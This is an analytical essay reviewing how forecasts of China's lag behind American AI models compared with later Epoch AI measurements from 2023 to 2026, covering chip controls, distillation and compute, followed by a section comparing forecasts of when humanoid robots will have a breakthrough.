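In June 2023 Helen Toner and her co-authors went further, writing in the magazine Foreign Affairs that China trailed by "years, not months", as ChinaTalk's *Putting China’s Top LLMs to the Test* recounts. The Foreign Affairs article cites Chinese researchers who thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. Toner was responding to the worry that regulation would let China overtake the US, and a long lag supported her case.

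As a forecast, the estimate was too pessimistic about China. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024. It is harder to tell whether the estimate was right when Toner made it, because Epoch AI's data starts in January 2023 and can't show the age of the American models that China had matched by that June.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, gave a more accurate estimate. In September 2024 he said the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months, according to NBC New York. Three months later DeepSeek released V3, which SemiAnalysis judged about equal to GPT-4o, then seven months old. On the index that yaroslavvb uses, V3 was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap in that record.

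### How R1 changed opinion

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on less advanced chips and at lower cost than its Western rivals. This challenged the common assumption that American sanctions were holding China back.

Lee changed his estimate within two months. Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025) quotes him as saying that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now probably three months behind in some areas. He thought China was ahead in others, such as the software that runs large groups of chips. In May the security company Recorded Future (2025) used public rankings, in which people vote for the better of two answers, to estimate a lag of three to six months. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser,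 gave the same range in June.

The boldest forecast came from the American think tank RAND, whose *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in May that China would probably match American models' abilities that year. By late December, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, almost nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They were still below OpenAI's o3, released in April, so they lagged by more than eight months. RAND was right, however, that the US would keep a large advantage in computing power.

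R1 probably misled forecasters because it was a jump rather than part of a steady trend. OpenAI had just shown that reasoning greatly improved a model, and DeepSeek reproduced the method unusually fast. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. A forecaster who treated that moment as typical would have expected the rest of the gap to close soon.

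| Date | Forecaster | Estimate or forecast | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner and co-authors | At least 2–3 years behind | China passed GPT-4 after 14 months |
| September 2024 | Lee | 6–9 months behind | DeepSeek V3 was 7–10 months behind in December |
| March 2025 | Lee | 3 months behind in some areas | No overall lag under 4 months from 2023 to 2025 |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months behind | Same |
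| May 2025 | RAND | Level with the US in 2025 | More than 8 months behind at the end of the year |

The last three measurements come from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, and its results depend on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models trailed by an average of only three months on the same index, and most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. An error of a month or two in these forecasts therefore means little, but RAND's error was much larger.

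Forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the latest news. They were too pessimistic about China when its chatbots disappointed in 2023 and too optimistic after DeepSeek released R1.

### The same swing in 2026

Opinion shifted again in 2026. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited figures from the research service Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 6%, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

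Percentages like these make the gap look smaller than it is. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index was also about 6% below the best American one, but China was more than eight months behind. Percentages from different indexes also can't be combined to show a trend.

In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) carried a headline about China closing the gap. Two months later, after new chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described an industry in sudden trouble. The outlook changed because analysts now expected Chinese labs to have fewer chips and less training data in the future. Chinese models had not become worse in those two months, and Moonshot had released a strong new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

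In the more hopeful period, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured how long open models had taken to reach each level of the closed ones, and extended the shrinking delay until it reached zero on the date in the title. On that same day, Raschka's calculation put the best open-weight model about three months behind. A straight line through falling numbers always reaches zero eventually, but a lab that learns by following others has no particular reason to catch up by the date found by extending that line.

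### Current forecasts of the lag

Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on November 27, that export controls, immature Chinese chips and the distillation crackdown could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind American ones. A nine-month lag would not be unusual, since Epoch AI has measured lags of four to 14 months since 2023.

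Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the US and its allies could secure a much larger lead, of 12 to 24 months, by 2028 if they close loopholes in the chip controls and stop large-scale distillation. In the paper's other scenario they do neither, and Chinese labs catch up with the frontier or even overtake it. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wrote the paper to argue for these policies, so it had a reason to make the two outcomes look far apart.

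The lower end of Anthropic's range, a 12-month American lead, is much more plausible than the upper end of 24 months. Suppose China was three months behind in December 2026. To be 12 months behind two years later, its labs would have to make only 15 months' worth of American progress in 24 months, which is possible if they lose much of their computing power. To be 24 months behind, they would have to make only three months' worth, which is close to standing still. Even if China was eight months behind at the start, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, its labs would have to advance at only a third of the American pace to end up 24 months behind.

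### Forecasts of computing power

The Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It expects the gap to grow to 17 times by 2027. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both forecasts assume that the companies keep to their plans and that China can't buy many foreign chips.

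By the formula in the section on computing power, each doubling of China's deficit adds about three months to the lag if budgets grow in both countries and about five if they don't. If Huawei were China's only source of chips, the fall from 4% to 2% would lengthen a three-month lag to roughly six to eight months. But Chinese labs still have chips they bought earlier, so the lag should grow more slowly than that.

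*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares the largest single project in each country instead of national totals. It assumes that China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's AI computing power into one national effort. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much. So far both shares look too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 8% or 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that all of China had about 8%, including smuggled chips. Chinese labs were also still competing with one another in late 2026.

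### What could widen the gap

Tighter chip controls are the most immediate reason to expect a longer lag. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could double. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its earlier pace in 2028. These statements are fairly credible because they are bad news for the companies' investors.

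*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the reasoning behind the chip controls. OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and some experts think a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. If so, a country without access to the best chips would be unable to compete. But Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a reason to doubt that final training runs will grow that fast. The controls would still limit a lab's experiments and the number of users it can serve.

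A second mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic expects models to help more and more with building their successors, which would compound the advantage that labs with more computing power already have in running experiments.

A country could fall well behind in AI ability while its lag in months still looked modest. In an invented example, two countries' scores both rise by 14 points a year, and one country is three months behind. AI then raises the leader's pace to 21 points a year and the follower's to 16. After a year, the gap in scores has grown from 3.5 points to 8.5, but the lag has grown only from three months to about five.

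Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up research in each country's labs. Labs in the trailing country also benefit, since they can use their own models and any others available to them. A lab that can't run enough experiments gains little from an AI that suggests more of them.

Money could also widen the gap. According to Interconnects, the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because labs need revenue to fund their next round of investment. On that view, a Chinese lab with excellent researchers could still fall behind because its customers pay too little.

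### What could narrow it

Better Chinese chips would remove the main constraint, and memory may improve first. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts China only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and forecasts that it will catch up in 2027 or 2028. In 2026, the Chinese memory maker CXMT is shipping a type of this memory that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. CXMT's quarterly revenue rose from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion in late 2025, so it has far more money to expand.

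Futurum may be right about memory without the overall gap closing by 2028, because Huawei's chips would still be much less dense than Nvidia's.

The United States could also narrow the gap by allowing large exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Forecasts of China's lag therefore depend partly on American export policy, which changed several times in 2025 and 2026.

Published methods also help Chinese labs keep up, and R1 is the best example of how quickly this can happen. But American labs now publish less about their best models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their own best models private. If that continues, Chinese labs will also learn less from one another.

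China would also find it easier to catch up if scaling up models brought smaller gains, because the American advantage in chips would then matter less. Caixin Global's account of the Stanford report mentions diminishing returns, but the top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising faster since 2024. Diminishing returns might shrink the gap later, but for now they aren't evidence that it is shrinking.

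A longer lag in 2027 seems more likely than a shorter one, because the new restrictions take effect immediately, while Chinese chip production will take years to catch up. Given the record of past forecasts, though, one strong Chinese release could make that judgment look wrong within weeks.

### When will robots have their breakthrough?

Forecasts for robots are harder to compare because people use similar phrases for different events. Gao Yang of Spirit AI told Reuters in September 2026 that robots would reach the "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027. A robot given a spoken instruction would then take reasonable steps to "attempt the task", AsiaOne reports. The article's opening describes this as completing most general-purpose tasks, which is a much stronger claim than Gao's words support. Gao also said robots still had trouble unscrewing bottle caps and doing tasks they had not seen before.

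OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, about two and a half years before ChatGPT brought AI to the public. If robots took equally long to make the same step, Gao's milestone in mid-2027 would lead to a "ChatGPT moment" around the end of 2029.

That falls within the range given by Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree. In July 2026, Chen said the "GPT moment" for robots, a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT's, was two to five years away, according to KrASIA's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away* (2026). Chen expects trials to dominate through 2027 and commercial deployment to follow by 2030, with robots beginning to help with a broader range of general labor only after that. The speakers at the World Robot Conference whom Yicai Global reported on were forecasting a still later stage, the large-scale use of robots.

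American forecasts from 2025 give similar dates. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that factories would use humanoids widely in less than five years. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September that his median estimate for a robot able to run a household by itself was about five years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Predicted date |
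|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | September 2026 | Robots sensibly attempt spoken tasks | Mid-2027 |
| Gao | September 2026 | First industrial uses | 2027–2028 |
| Gao | September 2026 | Simple jobs in shops and other services | From late 2028 |
| Irving Chen | July 2026 | Breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT | 2028–2031 |
| Irving Chen | July 2026 | Commercial deployment | By 2030 |
| World Robot Conference speakers | August 2026 | Large-scale deployment | 2029–2034 |
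| Huang | March 2025 | Wide use in factories | Before March 2030 |
| Levine | September 2025 | A robot runs a household by itself | About 2030 |

Gao thinks homes will be far harder than factories or shops and gives no date for them. Levine's forecast is therefore the most ambitious in the table, even though its date is later than Gao's. None of these forecasts compares China with the US, so they don't show which country will reach these goals first. Most of the forecasters sell robots, robot models or chips.

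Companies' earlier forecasts for robots have mostly been too optimistic. Foxconn missed its target of a million factory robots by a wide margin. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped it would be making large numbers for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using its humanoid, Optimus, in a material way. Makers outside China also seem to have shipped few humanoids in the first half of 2026.

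Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, made a more cautious forecast that has held up better. In January 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate before 2026 a robot able to get around almost any American home, and that no such product, even an expensive one, would arrive before 2030. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes came in September 2026, and its robots failed 44% of the time.
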